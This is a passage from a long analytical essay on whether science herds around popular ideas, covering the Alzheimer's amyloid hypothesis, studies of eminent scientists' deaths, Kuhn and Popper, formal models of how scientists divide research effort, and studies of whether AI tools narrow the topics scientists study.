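Written reviews are better evidence. Bio-IT World's *How an outsider bucked prevailing Alzheimers theory clawed for validation* (2018) drew attention to another STAT article, about the neurobiologist Robert Moir, who suspected that amyloid-beta helps defend the brain against microbes. One reviewer of his application for government funding thought his idea might fill serious gaps in knowledge. Another thought the work would add little, and a third complained that nobody had proved microbes were involved. Moir needed the grant to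 collect the evidence the third reviewer wanted. Biologists have a similar problem when they try to justify tools for proteins that nobody has studied. Still, this was only one application, and its reviewers disagreed.

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the antibody aducanumab because it removed plaques, before anyone had firmly shown that it helped patients. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* (2026) argues that accepting plaque removal as a sign of benefit gave companies a reason to stay with amyloid, and that the money they had already spent made them reluctant to stop. This is plausible, but the paper's account of how companies made these decisions is a stylized illustration that doesn't draw on minutes of real meetings.

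To show that panels discriminated against rival ideas, researchers would need the rejected proposals. They could remove the applicants' names and ask new reviewers to compare amyloid proposals with others of similar quality.

Defenders can point out that geneticists published their evidence, so other scientists could judge it. The early enthusiasm was therefore unlike an informational cascade, in which people copy others' choices without seeing the evidence behind them. Christian Behl's *In 2024, the amyloid-cascade-hypothesis still remains a working hypothesis* (2024) criticizes the narrow focus on amyloid but credits supporters with openly admitting that other factors may be involved. Another critic, the neuroscientist Karl Herrup, reported in *Fallacies in Neuroscience* (2022) that companies were increasingly testing treatments unrelated to amyloid. He was much less hopeful that the field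 would face the hypothesis's logical weaknesses, since many salaries depended on it.

### Failed trials, approved drugs and a retracted paper

Treatments aimed at amyloid failed for about 30 years. Researchers stopped giving patients an early vaccine in 2002 after some developed brain inflammation. Several drugs that blocked the production of amyloid-beta also failed, and some made patients' thinking worse. Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab in March 2019 because the drug didn't seem to help, according to Scientific American's *A Harder Look at Alzheimer's Causes and Treatments*. Months later, Biogen announced that a new analysis showed a benefit for some people on the highest doses in one trial. The FDA later approved the drug against the advice of its outside experts, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

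Supporters could explain many failures by arguing that the drugs removed too little amyloid or that patients received them too late. But these explanations make the hypothesis hard to refute. *Are current etiological theories of Alzheimer's disease falsifiable?* (2025) cites a study in which more than 60 percent of people over 85 had substantial amyloid but fewer than 10 percent developed dementia, and criticizes researchers for adjusting the hypothesis to fit such findings. The adjustment may be right in this case, because if plaques appear many years before symptoms, many old people will die before the symptoms start.

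Lecanemab and donanemab, two newer antibodies, did slow decline in large trials, which reported their results in 2022 and 2023. The main figures below come from an 18-point scale of thinking and everyday functioning, on which a higher score is worse:

| Result after about 18 months | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
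| Average worsening on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points (27%) | 0.70 points (29%) |
| Brain swelling on scans, drug and placebo | 12.6% and 1.7% | 24.0% and 2.1% |

Most of the swelling caused no symptoms, but it can be dangerous. Investigators in the donanemab trial linked three deaths to the drug.

Nonino and colleagues averaged the antibody trials and found an effect of 0.12 standard deviations on the same scale, about an eighth of the typical spread in patients' scores. They judged this trivial and recommended that researchers turn to other mechanisms. The antibodies didn't increase deaths overall, but Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* reports brain swelling in 119 of every 1,000 people who took them, compared with 12 on placebo.

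Many Alzheimer's researchers objected to the Cochrane review. The UK Dementia Research Institute responded that averaging failed and successful drugs makes the successful ones look weaker. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or that companies had withdrawn. Ross Dunne of the University of Manchester told the Alzheimer's Society that five trials hadn't required tests to confirm that participants had Alzheimer's. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Cochrane review of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's Disease*, John Hardy, who helped propose the hypothesis, also objected to combining drugs that work differently, while the pharmacy professor Ian Maidment praised the review's methods.

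The objection is a good reason to ignore the average when judging lecanemab and donanemab, but their own effects are also small. Neither drug reached the minimum 1-point difference on the 18-point scale that researchers often require before calling an effect noticeable to patients. Maria Carrillo of the Alzheimer's Association told HealthDay that patients in ordinary clinics were getting clinically meaningful benefits similar to those in the trials. A small difference could also grow with longer treatment. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Morbus Alzheimer* (2026) reports that lecanemab's effect may last five years, although the main trial had no placebo group after 18 months, when everyone could take the drug.

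The hypothesis also suffered from a scandal. In 2006, Sylvain Lesné and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a particular cluster of amyloid-beta impaired memory in rats. The journalist Charles Piller recalls in *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer's Cure* that in December 2021 a whistleblower contacted him about apparent misconduct. In 2022 he reported signs of doctored images in the 2006 paper, and *Nature* retracted it in 2024.

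Some laboratories may have pursued an unimportant cluster because of Lesné's paper, but the case for amyloid never depended on that paper. The main genetic discoveries came earlier, and lecanemab was developed from Lannfelt's work on the Swedish family, which he published five years before Lesné's.

### Why the results leave the dispute open

The failed trials don't prove that funders chose badly, because a hypothesis can deserve the most attention and still turn out to be wrong. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* also covers treatments aimed at other targets, and those failed to change the course of the disease too. Moving money from amyloid to its rivals might have led to failed trials of more kinds of treatment. But if the rivals received less basic research, their drugs may have been less well prepared for trials.

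The approvals show that removing amyloid can help a little, but they don't show that a fourth or fifth antibody was a better investment than a first serious trial of something else. Bryce Vissel, one of the critics from 2014, told AusSMC in *Anti-amyloid drugs for Alzheimers don't seem to work* that amyloid plays a role in the disease but doesn't explain the dementia by itself. Someone who holds that view can welcome lecanemab and still think the field was too narrow.

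Recent results for tau are just as ambiguous. In *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, Volpe (2026) describes a mid-stage trial of diranersen, a drug that lowers tau. After 96 weeks, people on one dose had declined 38 percent less than those first assigned to placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the 18-point scale. If larger trials confirm this, critics could say that tau deserved more money sooner, but supporters could answer that the amyloid hypothesis always included tau as a later step.

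Another trial, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, is testing whether treatment before symptoms appear can delay the disease, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026). A clear success would support the claim that patients in earlier trials were treated too late. But whether funders divided their money well in 2000 depends on what they could have known then, and on how a field should split its effort between rival approaches when nobody knows which is right.

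### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this claim across the life sciences. They studied what happened to the research areas of 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61.

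Azoulay and colleagues used a PubMed tool to find papers on topics closely related to each paper that a scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. Each set counted as a subfield. These subfields were small, averaging about 76 papers when the scientist died. They then compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star scientist with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive. They matched the stars by age, and the stars' papers by journal, year, number of authors and citations.

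After a death, the star's former co-authors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more, and within five years their extra papers made up for the loss. NIH grants followed a similar pattern. The increase was largest among the most influential papers:

| Citation rank among biomedical papers from the same year | Change in papers by scientists who had never worked with the star |
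|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Top 25 to top 5 percent | +13% |
| Top 5 to top 1 percent | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

The fall in the bottom quarter could be due to chance, but the increases are too large for that. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established competitors. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, but they cited more recent research, relied less on the star's work, and didn't usually overturn earlier findings.

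Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders mostly stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a famous expert. This fits their finding that newcomers arrived mainly after the deaths of the most eminent scientists. Where the star had an above-average citation record, papers by scientists outside the star's circle rose by 13 percent, compared with about 4 percent elsewhere. Stars could have kept outsiders away by rejecting their papers and grants, but in the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant panels and another three edited journals.

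Stars without an official position can still influence a field by reviewing papers, advising on hiring or speaking to a colleague on a panel, and the study had no record of any of that. It did find hints that former co-authors acted as gatekeepers. Fewer newcomers arrived when more of the star's co-authors had served on NIH panels or seemed to hold editorial positions, or when those co-authors received more of the subfield's funding. These comparisons are correlations, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

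The study supports the complaint that powerful scientists can keep new ideas out, but it suggests that they often do so without trying. It can't show that this happened in amyloid research. One scientist's death can change a subfield of 76 papers much more easily than it can change the standing of a hypothesis backed by thousands of researchers and several drug companies.

It is also unclear whether science gained overall. The newcomers didn't publish more in total, so their extra papers in the field replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Gatekeeping may also help a young field build on shared methods, and the chance to lead a field may encourage scientists to take risks. In a 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their positions "a bit too long". In the published version, they dropped that conclusion and called the effect on society ambiguous.

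## Defenses of incremental research and the models that test them

A field that keeps newcomers out may still benefit from its members' shared methods and assumptions. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn made the best-known argument for this view. He thought scientists must take most of their field's ideas for granted to do work detailed enough to find out where those ideas fail. Later philosophers used mathematical models to study how a field should divide its scientists between rival approaches, and whether caution can spread without anyone choosing it.

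### How tradition can lead to change

Kuhn presented his argument in 1959, two years after Sputnik, at a University of Utah conference on how to recognize creative scientific talent. Many participants believed that creative scientists free their minds of accepted opinion. In his talk, "The Essential Tension", Kuhn replied that a successful scientist has to be a traditionalist as well as a rebel. He claimed that work within a deeply ingrained tradition seems "more productive of tradition-shattering novelties" than work without shared standards (quoted on the website Art & Organism).

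In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn called traditional research normal science and compared it to solving puzzles. Scientists who agree on the fundamentals don't have to defend them in every paper, so they can spend years on narrow questions and expensive instruments. They also know quite precisely what they should find, so a result that doesn't fit, which Kuhn called an anomaly, stands out. Most anomalies turn out to have ordinary explanations, but a few resist every attempt to explain them, and then scientists begin to take other theories seriously. Normal science therefore shows other scientists where to look for revolutionary discoveries, even though the people doing it aren't trying to make them.

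Mercury's orbit is a good example. By the mid-nineteenth century, astronomers had spent generations calculating orbits with Newton's theory, and they found that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than the theory predicted. The difference was later put at 43 arcseconds per century, or about a hundredth of a degree. Nobody without a detailed theory and long records would have noticed it. Astronomers looked for an unseen planet, since the same approach had led them to Neptune in 1846. There was no such planet, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity.

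### Popper's reply

The philosopher Karl Popper answered Kuhn in "Normal Science and Its Dangers" (1970), an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's collection *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. He accepted that normal science exists and admitted he had been only dimly aware of it. But he called the normal scientist "a person one ought to be sorry for", someone who had learned techniques without learning to question them. He thought this attitude would endanger science, and even civilization, if it became the norm.

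Popper also rejected Kuhn's historical claim that a mature field normally has one dominant theory. He pointed out that at least three theories of matter had competed since antiquity, and that their supporters had argued fruitfully throughout. He thought scientists could have a rational discussion without first agreeing on fundamentals. Arguing across frameworks is harder, he wrote, but scientists did it when they compared Newton's theory with Einstein's.

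Popper and Kuhn were closer on incremental work than their debate suggests. Popper thought science needed some dogmatism, because scientists who give in to criticism too easily never learn how powerful their theories are. Astronomers would have missed Neptune, for example, if they had abandoned Newton's theory at the first sign of trouble. He thought descriptive botany, his example of an unrevolutionary science, was full of real problems. He objected more to scientists who don't think critically, and who accept a new theory only once it becomes fashionable "by a kind of bandwagon effect". The second complaint comes close to accusing them of herding.

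Neither Kuhn nor Popper had much evidence about what most scientists do. In the same collection, the historian L. Pearce Williams noted that Michael Faraday's published papers on electricity from the 1830s look like textbook normal science, with each step following from the last. But Faraday's diary and letters show that he had been testing basic ideas about matter and force since 1821. As evidence against Popper, Williams pointed out that from 1870 to 1900, scientists studying the light that elements emit mostly mapped it in finer detail and refuted very little, yet nobody would deny that they were doing science.

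Uzzi and his co-authors found some support for Kuhn's view in citation data, where the most successful papers add a few unusual combinations to a very conventional base. But Kuhn's account depends on somebody doing the detailed work that would expose a mistake. The philosopher Kevin Zollman describes how this went wrong in research on stomach ulcers. Doctors had suspected since 1875 that bacteria caused ulcers, and for decades this idea competed with the theory that stomach acid did. In 1954, a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant species well. Most researchers then dropped the idea for about 20 years, and when a Greek doctor treated ulcers with antibiotics, the authorities fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later identified the bacterium, for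 which they won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Researchers in those years did plenty of careful work, but nearly all of it was on stomach acid. That work eventually revealed a problem, since by 1978 doctors were widely reporting that ulcers came back when patients stopped taking acid-reducing drugs. So Kuhn's process worked, but it would probably have worked sooner if a few more people had kept looking for bacteria.

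### Ten scientists and two methods

A researcher who read Palmer's study and gave up on bacteria was acting reasonably, but almost everyone did the same, and that was the problem. Kuhn described the general difficulty in 1977, writing that if all scientists applied the same rule to the same evidence, they would all change their minds at once. Kitcher illustrated it with a story about chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule and can either use X-rays or build models by guesswork. Each chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use them, and they still haven't found the structure because only guesswork would have succeeded.

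The difficulty is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that ten scientists can choose between two methods, and that *n* scientists working on a method have the following chance of success:

- better method: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)
- worse method: 0.4 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

The better method's chance of success can't exceed 60 percent, and each extra scientist halves the remaining gap to that limit. Here both methods can succeed, independently of each other, whereas Kitcher assumed, to keep the algebra short, that at most one could.

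| Scientists on the better and worse methods | Better method succeeds | Worse method succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 59.9% | 0% | 59.9% |
| 9 and 1 | 59.9% | 20.0% | 67.9% |
| 8 and 2 | 59.8% | 30.0% | 71.8% |
| 7 and 3 | 59.5% | 35.0% | 73.7% |
| 6 and 4 | 59.1% | 37.5% | 74.4% |
| 5 and 5 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 74.4% |

A split of six and four is best, but only slightly better than five and five. The first scientist to leave the better method raises the group's chance of success by 8 percentage points, because the tenth scientist there was adding almost nothing.

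Kitcher showed that selfish scientists might split up this way, though scientists who cared only about using the method most likely to succeed never would. Suppose each successful method earns one prize, and everyone who used it has an equal chance of winning. When all ten use the better method, each has a 6 percent chance of a prize, while anyone who switched alone would have a 20 percent chance. Scientists therefore keep switching until six use the better method and four use the worse one. The split then lasts because switching would lower anyone's chance, from 9.8 to 7.8 percent for a scientist on the better method and from 9.4 to 8.5 percent for one on the worse.

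Under the priority rule, researchers using the two methods would compete for a single prize. If a coin toss decides which method came first when both succeed, the lasting split becomes seven and three. The group then has a 73.7 percent chance of success, still far better than 59.9 percent. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used similar reasoning to explain why the rule exists. Repeating a discovery does little for society, so a good reward system should discourage too many people from chasing the same one.

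### Where the division of labor breaks down

The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon argued that the models of Kitcher and Strevens give quite different results if one slightly weakens two key assumptions. The models assume that scientists know how many others are using each method and how likely each method is to succeed. In the example, suppose all ten scientists wrongly believed that the worse method had at most a 10 percent chance of success. The first to switch would expect a 5 percent chance of a prize, compared with 6 percent for staying, so nobody would switch. Scientists are especially likely to make this mistake about a method that hardly anyone has tried.

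Everyone in a large field may also stay with one method even when they all know the odds. Kitcher considered methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. Suppose a field has 100 scientists and each method needs 30 to reach its full chance of success, again 60 percent for one and 40 percent for the other. By Kitcher's formula, a scientist who moves alone to the worse method has about a 0.13 percent chance of a prize, compared with 0.6 percent for each one who stays. But if six move together, each has about a 0.69 percent chance, and others then have a reason to follow. Kitcher therefore saw some benefit in laboratory heads who can take a whole group with them. If nobody can organize such a move, all 100 scientists stay with the better method, and the field has a 60 percent chance of success instead of the 76 percent it could reach by pursuing both.

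The priority rule has another weakness, which directly affects incremental research. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, points out that Strevens's argument assumes published discoveries hold up when other scientists repeat the work. Many don't, so somebody has to check them, but the priority rule rewards only the first discoverer and gives the checker very little credit.

Choosing between theories is harder to model than choosing between methods, because work on a false theory may be wasted. Kitcher imagined two rival theories, one of which must be true. In his model, dividing the field is better than putting everyone on the likelier theory when

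*p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁

Here *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true, and *p* is the chance that the true one overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. *u*₁ is the value of having everyone work on the true theory from the start, and *u*₂ is the smaller value of finding out which is true after dividing the field. Suppose *u*₂ is half of *u*₁. If the probabilities are 55 and 45 percent, the field should divide as long as *p* is above 20 percent. If they are 80 and 20 percent, *p* would have to be above 120 percent, which is impossible, so everyone should work on the more likely theory.

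Kitcher was mainly interested in cases where rival approaches look about equally promising, and the second result assumes that a field's choice is final, whereas real scientists can change course after a few bad years. Still, the calculation shows that a field can concentrate heavily on one approach without making a mistake. Whether Alzheimer's researchers were right to concentrate on amyloid depends partly on how much more promising than the alternatives the genetic evidence had made it.

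### When slower communication helps

Zollman asked what happens when scientists have to learn the odds, which Kitcher's scientists know from the start. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) explains his model with doctors who must choose between two drugs. The old drug works 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent, but the doctors don't know that the new one is better. In each round, every doctor gives many patients the drug they think is better, then revises that opinion using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

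The danger is that the doctors will all give up on the better drug, since they will then collect no more results that could change their minds. Zollman found that groups in which everyone talked to everyone else agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the wrong drug, because an unlucky set of results reached everyone at once. When each doctor was in touch with only two others, some hadn't heard about the unlucky results and kept using the better drug, and their results eventually persuaded the others to return to it.

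Zollman's best-connected groups can fail because they stop gathering evidence. This failure isn't an informational cascade, since everyone in these groups sees all the evidence gathered so far.

In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman showed that stubbornness can have the same effect as slow communication. Doctors who began with more extreme opinions took longer to give up on either drug. But doctors who were stubborn and also poorly connected never agreed. He concluded that a field needs *transient* diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends.

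Rosenstock and colleagues tested how far this result extends. They varied the better drug's success rate from 50.1 to 70 percent and the number of doctors from 4 to 100, and ran at least 10,000 simulations for each combination. Having fewer connections helped only when learning was very hard, with few doctors, little data in each round and almost no difference between the drugs. Otherwise it only slowed the doctors' learning.

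Zollman had made the problem hard. In 1,000 patients, chance alone typically moves the success rate by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, 16 times the true difference between the drugs. If the better drug worked 55 percent of the time, the difference would be about three times as large as the noise, and the doctors would rarely be mistaken for long. Fields with very noisy data could also run larger studies, which would reduce the risk of error without keeping anyone uninformed.

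The ulcer case fits the model less well than it first seems to. Palmer's error came from using the wrong stain, not from an unlucky sample, so anyone who repeated his study the same way would probably have got the same answer. Keeping his paper from some researchers might have helped, but only if they had then used a different technique.

### Mavericks and followers

In another type of model, scientists search an unfamiliar landscape. Each spot is an approach to a research topic, and its height represents how significant the results would be. The scientists want to find the peaks, but they can't see them from a distance.

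Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, compared scientists who ignored one another with "followers", who preferred approaches that others had already tried, and "mavericks", who avoided them. Followers on their own did worse than scientists who ignored one another, but they did much better when mavericks were present. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of followers and mavericks would be ideal in many fields.

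This defense of incremental scientists does not hold up. Thoma (2013), in *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science*, pointed out that the results imply a field would do better still if everyone were a maverick.

Two years later, *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) reported a more serious problem, which was that Weisberg and Muldoon had misprogrammed two of their three types of scientist. The paper traced most of the apparent benefit of diversity to those errors. It also showed that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy. On more rugged landscapes, where scientists can't guess the overall shape from the part they know, learning from others helped only in particular circumstances.

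In *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto rewrote the original program in another language and got the same results. They also found that small changes to the rules the simulated scientists follow made an important difference. Rewriting a program can catch some mistakes but can't show that its rules are sensible.

*The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (Thoma, 2014) uses a different model, with "explorers" who look for new approaches and "extractors" who develop the fruitful ones. In this model, mixing the two types did help, provided that scientists were reasonably flexible and knew something about work unlike their own. This is better support for incremental research, because extractors resemble good incremental scientists more than followers do, in that they pursue promising results instead of going where others have been. Still, these models disagree,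 so it would be unwise to use any of them to decide how many explorers a real field needs.

### Caution that nobody chose

In the models so far, scientists choose what to work on. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, removed that choice to see whether a field could become cautious anyway. Her model has 100 laboratories, half cautious and half risk-taking. Cautious laboratories succeed 80 percent of the time and earn one unit of credit per success. Risk-taking laboratories succeed less often but earn more per success. Each risk-taking laboratory has its own success rate, and at least a quarter of them never succeed.

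In the model, an old laboratory closes after each round of research, and a student from a successful laboratory opens a new one. Students copy their adviser's attitude to risk. The model has no timid scientists or disapproving reviewers, so any trend comes from which laboratories produce new ones.

In O'Connor's model, frequent failure often didn't count against the risk-takers, though she had expected it to. Only the most successful laboratories produce new laboratories, and the most successful tend to be risk-takers who happened to have a good idea. Risk-taking spread more often as she made the process more competitive.

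Cautious laboratories did better when success was hard to pass on to students. An economist who builds models of household spending can teach students to build them too, but Einstein couldn't teach his students to repeat his success. When the students of risk-takers started with a random success rate, bold laboratories no longer produced many generations of successful ones. The table shows results for one set of conditions in which students inherited none of their adviser's success. The average for risk-taking laboratories follows from O'Connor's formula for their success rates and describes the start of the simulation.

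| Credit for a risky success | Average credit per round, risk-taking laboratories | Average credit per round, cautious laboratories | What usually took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.36 | 0.80 | Caution |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.80 | Each about equally often |
| Almost 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Risk-taking, every time |

O'Connor's model shows that a field can become cautious even if nobody in it prefers caution. But under these conditions, caution reliably prevailed only when risky work earned, on average, less than half as much credit as cautious work. When the two earned the same, risk-taking always prevailed. So the process was biased toward risk, and the model offers little reason to think that selection alone would eliminate risky research that was worth doing.

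The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford blames institutions instead. As O'Connor recounts, Stanford argued in 2015 that modern science has become more conservative because researchers depend on funding bodies and peer review, get their own laboratories later in life, and compete fiercely for jobs. He thinks this matters because the best theory may be one nobody has thought of yet, and risky research is more likely to produce it.

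Some of this fits the evidence on grants, since NIH was less likely to renew riskier projects and the penalty was often larger for newcomers. Gross and Bergstrom's model also shows how rewarding scientists for results can make them cautious. But Stanford's claim is about change over time, which is much harder to establish. Foster and colleagues found that the share of new chemical links hardly changed between 1983 and 2008. This doesn't refute him, because peer review and large-scale public funding were well established by 1983, and nobody has comparable figures from before then.

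O'Connor's results also cast doubt on one of the causes Stanford gives for conservatism, competition for jobs, but the two may be describing different effects. A young scientist with three years to earn a permanent post has good reason to choose a safe project, and O'Connor left that pressure out of her model. But if only the most successful scientists train the next generation, more of them may be people who took risks and succeeded. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

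### Do these arguments defend herding?

Kuhn gives a good defense of incremental work. To find out where a theory fails, scientists need to measure known effects more precisely or extend the theory to another case. Popper's view that some dogmatism is useful also supports this kind of research, as do the extractors in Thoma's model. Someone also needs to check other people's discoveries, even though the priority rule rewards this checking poorly.

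Kuhn's argument can justify how scientists study the popular genes, but it can't justify neglecting thousands of others, because it doesn't require everyone to work on the same topic. Biologists broadly agree about what genes are and how to study them, and they could use that knowledge to investigate the neglected genes.

Kitcher's models can justify a crowd when one theory is far ahead of its rivals, or when a method needs many people before it produces anything. In both situations, the work itself gives scientists a reason to join. The oncogene researchers Fujimura studied had such a reason if the shared probes and recipes made their experiments possible, but anyone who joined only because others had did not.

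The models offer almost no defense of that kind of copying. Zollman's groups were most likely to go wrong when they agreed too quickly, at least on hard problems, and Kitcher's examples show that the last few people add little to a crowded method. When the first of the ten scientists leaves for the neglected method, the popular one's chance of success falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a funder who turns that scientist down does almost nothing to protect the leading approach.

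## What AI tools have done to the range of topics studied

New tools can change which questions scientists take on, as chemical probes did for nuclear receptors. An AI tool might make neglected questions feasible to study, or it might draw scientists toward questions that already suit it. Hao, Xu and colleagues found signs of the second effect in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026). Scientists who used AI had more successful careers, but AI-assisted papers covered a narrower range of topics than other papers.

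### The careers of scientists who use AI

Hao and colleagues analyzed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics because researchers in those fields develop AI methods themselves. To find AI-assisted papers, they trained a language model on titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. Twelve experts labeled 1,320 papers to check the model. It scored 0.875 against their labels, where 1 would mean it found every AI-assisted paper and flagged no others.

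The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent of the total. "AI" is a broad category here, and the most common methods included principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, and neural networks that classify images. The model would have missed papers that used AI without mentioning it in the title or abstract.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't, and received 4.84 times more citations. They also led their first project sooner, after an average of 7.33 years instead of 8.70. (Hao and colleagues treated a paper's last author as the project leader.)

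These gaps probably exaggerate what AI does for a career. Hao and colleagues counted scientists as AI users once they had published an AI-assisted paper, and prolific scientists have more chances to do that. If every paper had a 0.75 percent chance of involving AI, someone with three papers would have about a 2 percent chance of being an AI user, and someone with 100 papers a 53 percent chance. AI users would therefore look more productive even if AI were useless. The gaps persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but that comparison doesn't fully solve the problem, because some of those scientists will have become prolific later for other reasons.

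### How much ground AI-assisted papers cover

To compare topics, Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each title and abstract into 768 numbers. The numbers work like coordinates, so papers on similar subjects are close together. The team drew 1,000 AI-assisted papers at random from a field, found their average position, *c*, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

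knowledge extent = the largest value of ‖*p* − *c*‖

One analysis compared the extent of the topics covered by 1,000 AI-assisted papers with that of 1,000 other papers from the same field, and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63 percent smaller for AI-assisted papers, which covered less ground in all six fields and in more than 70 percent of the 200 or so subfields. This measure depends on one outlying paper in each sample, but a second measure, based on how evenly the papers were spread, also showed AI-assisted work to be more concentrated.

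Hao and colleagues conclude that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". Their evidence doesn't establish this, because it compares AI-assisted papers with other papers rather than a field before and after AI arrived. In a field of 1,000 scientists, for example, 100 might study photographs of skin cancer, and 50 of those might start using AI to sort the photographs. The AI-assisted papers would all be about skin cancer, so they would cover less ground than the rest, even though nobody had changed topic and the field was as broad as before.

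Papers that share any method may resemble one another. Papers based on electron microscopy would probably cover a narrower range of topics than a random sample of other papers, but few people would conclude that microscopes had narrowed science. Most AI-assisted papers are also fairly recent, because their share of all papers has grown about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology since 1980, while the other papers are spread over more of those 45 years. Hao and colleagues describe sampling papers by field but not by year. If they didn't match the years, the other papers may look more varied partly because scientific interests changed over the decades.

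They also measured how often papers that cite the same work cite each other. If *n* papers cite a work, and *k* pairs of them are linked by a citation, then

engagement = 2*k* / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Engagement, the share of pairs of papers that are linked, was 22 percent lower among papers citing AI-assisted work. Ten papers make 45 pairs, so if nine pairs were linked, engagement would be 20 percent. Engagement 22 percent lower than that would mean about seven linked pairs. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which scientists gather around a popular paper without building on one another's work.

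A more benign explanation is that papers citing an AI-assisted paper covered a 3.46 percent wider range of topics than those citing a paper done without AI. A heart specialist and a geologist might both cite a paper on classifying images but have little reason to cite each other.

As evidence of duplicated work, Hao and colleagues point out that the closest pairs of papers that don't cite each other are much closer than the closest pairs that do. But their sample had ten times as many unlinked pairs, so it was more likely to include a few extremely close ones. The median unlinked pair was 18 percent farther apart than the median linked pair.

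### The pull of plentiful data

Hao and colleagues think AI use is concentrated because AI works best where data are plentiful. A dermatologist with 100,000 labeled photographs can train a program to recognize skin cancer, but a chemist studying how life began has no comparable data. If scientists who use AI publish more and get promoted sooner, a student choosing between the two subjects has a reason to prefer dermatology.

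Their data partly support this. AI use was almost unrelated to a subject's topicality, the impact of its earlier papers or its priority for funders, but it was more common where data were abundant. The lack of a strong link to topicality, impact or funding priority counts against the simplest alternative, that AI users happened to come from fashionable subjects. But the data don't rule out cases like the skin cancer example, where the AI users were already working in a data-rich subject. Subjects also tend to have plentiful data because many people have worked on them.

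AI narrows science only if scientists change topics to use it, or if it helps researchers in data-rich subjects win jobs and grants that would otherwise go to people in other subjects. To find out whether either happens, researchers would need to follow individual scientists' topics before and after they started using AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

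The explanation may also apply less well to large language models. A scientist who trains an image classifier needs many images from their own subject, but one who asks a language model to write code or summarize papers needs no such data, although the model's training text will cover popular subjects more fully. Nearly all of the period that Hao and colleagues studied came before these models were in wide use, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. They found similar patterns in the years since, but they call that analysis preliminary.

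### Whole fields over time

If AI had already narrowed science as a whole, papers in the same field should have become more alike. Bekkerman and colleagues looked for this in the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year and field, they drew 100,000 random pairs of papers and compared the technical terms in each pair. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. In the simple case where both papers use the same number of terms, all equally often, and share a fraction *s* of them, the distance is

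√(1 − *s*)

Two papers that share one term in ten are therefore 0.95 apart. Random pairs of papers share few terms, so the averages are close to 1 and small changes can be important. A fall from 0.98 to 0.964, for example, would mean the shared fraction had risen from 4 to 7 percent.

Diversity among computer science papers fell by 0.016 over the decade, a decline that began before chatbots, while physics and mathematics hardly changed. Biomedical papers also seemed to grow more alike, especially after 2022, but much of the similarity came from standard wording about licenses, conflicts of interest and data availability. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, most of the decline in biomedicine disappeared.

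The remaining results in biomedicine are hard to interpret. Papers in the health sciences still seemed to converge faster after 2022, but this depended entirely on the figures for 2025. The results for the life sciences were inconclusive. With only three years of data since 2022, Bekkerman and colleagues could limit how much faster these fields might be narrowing, but couldn't rule out that the narrowing had sped up.

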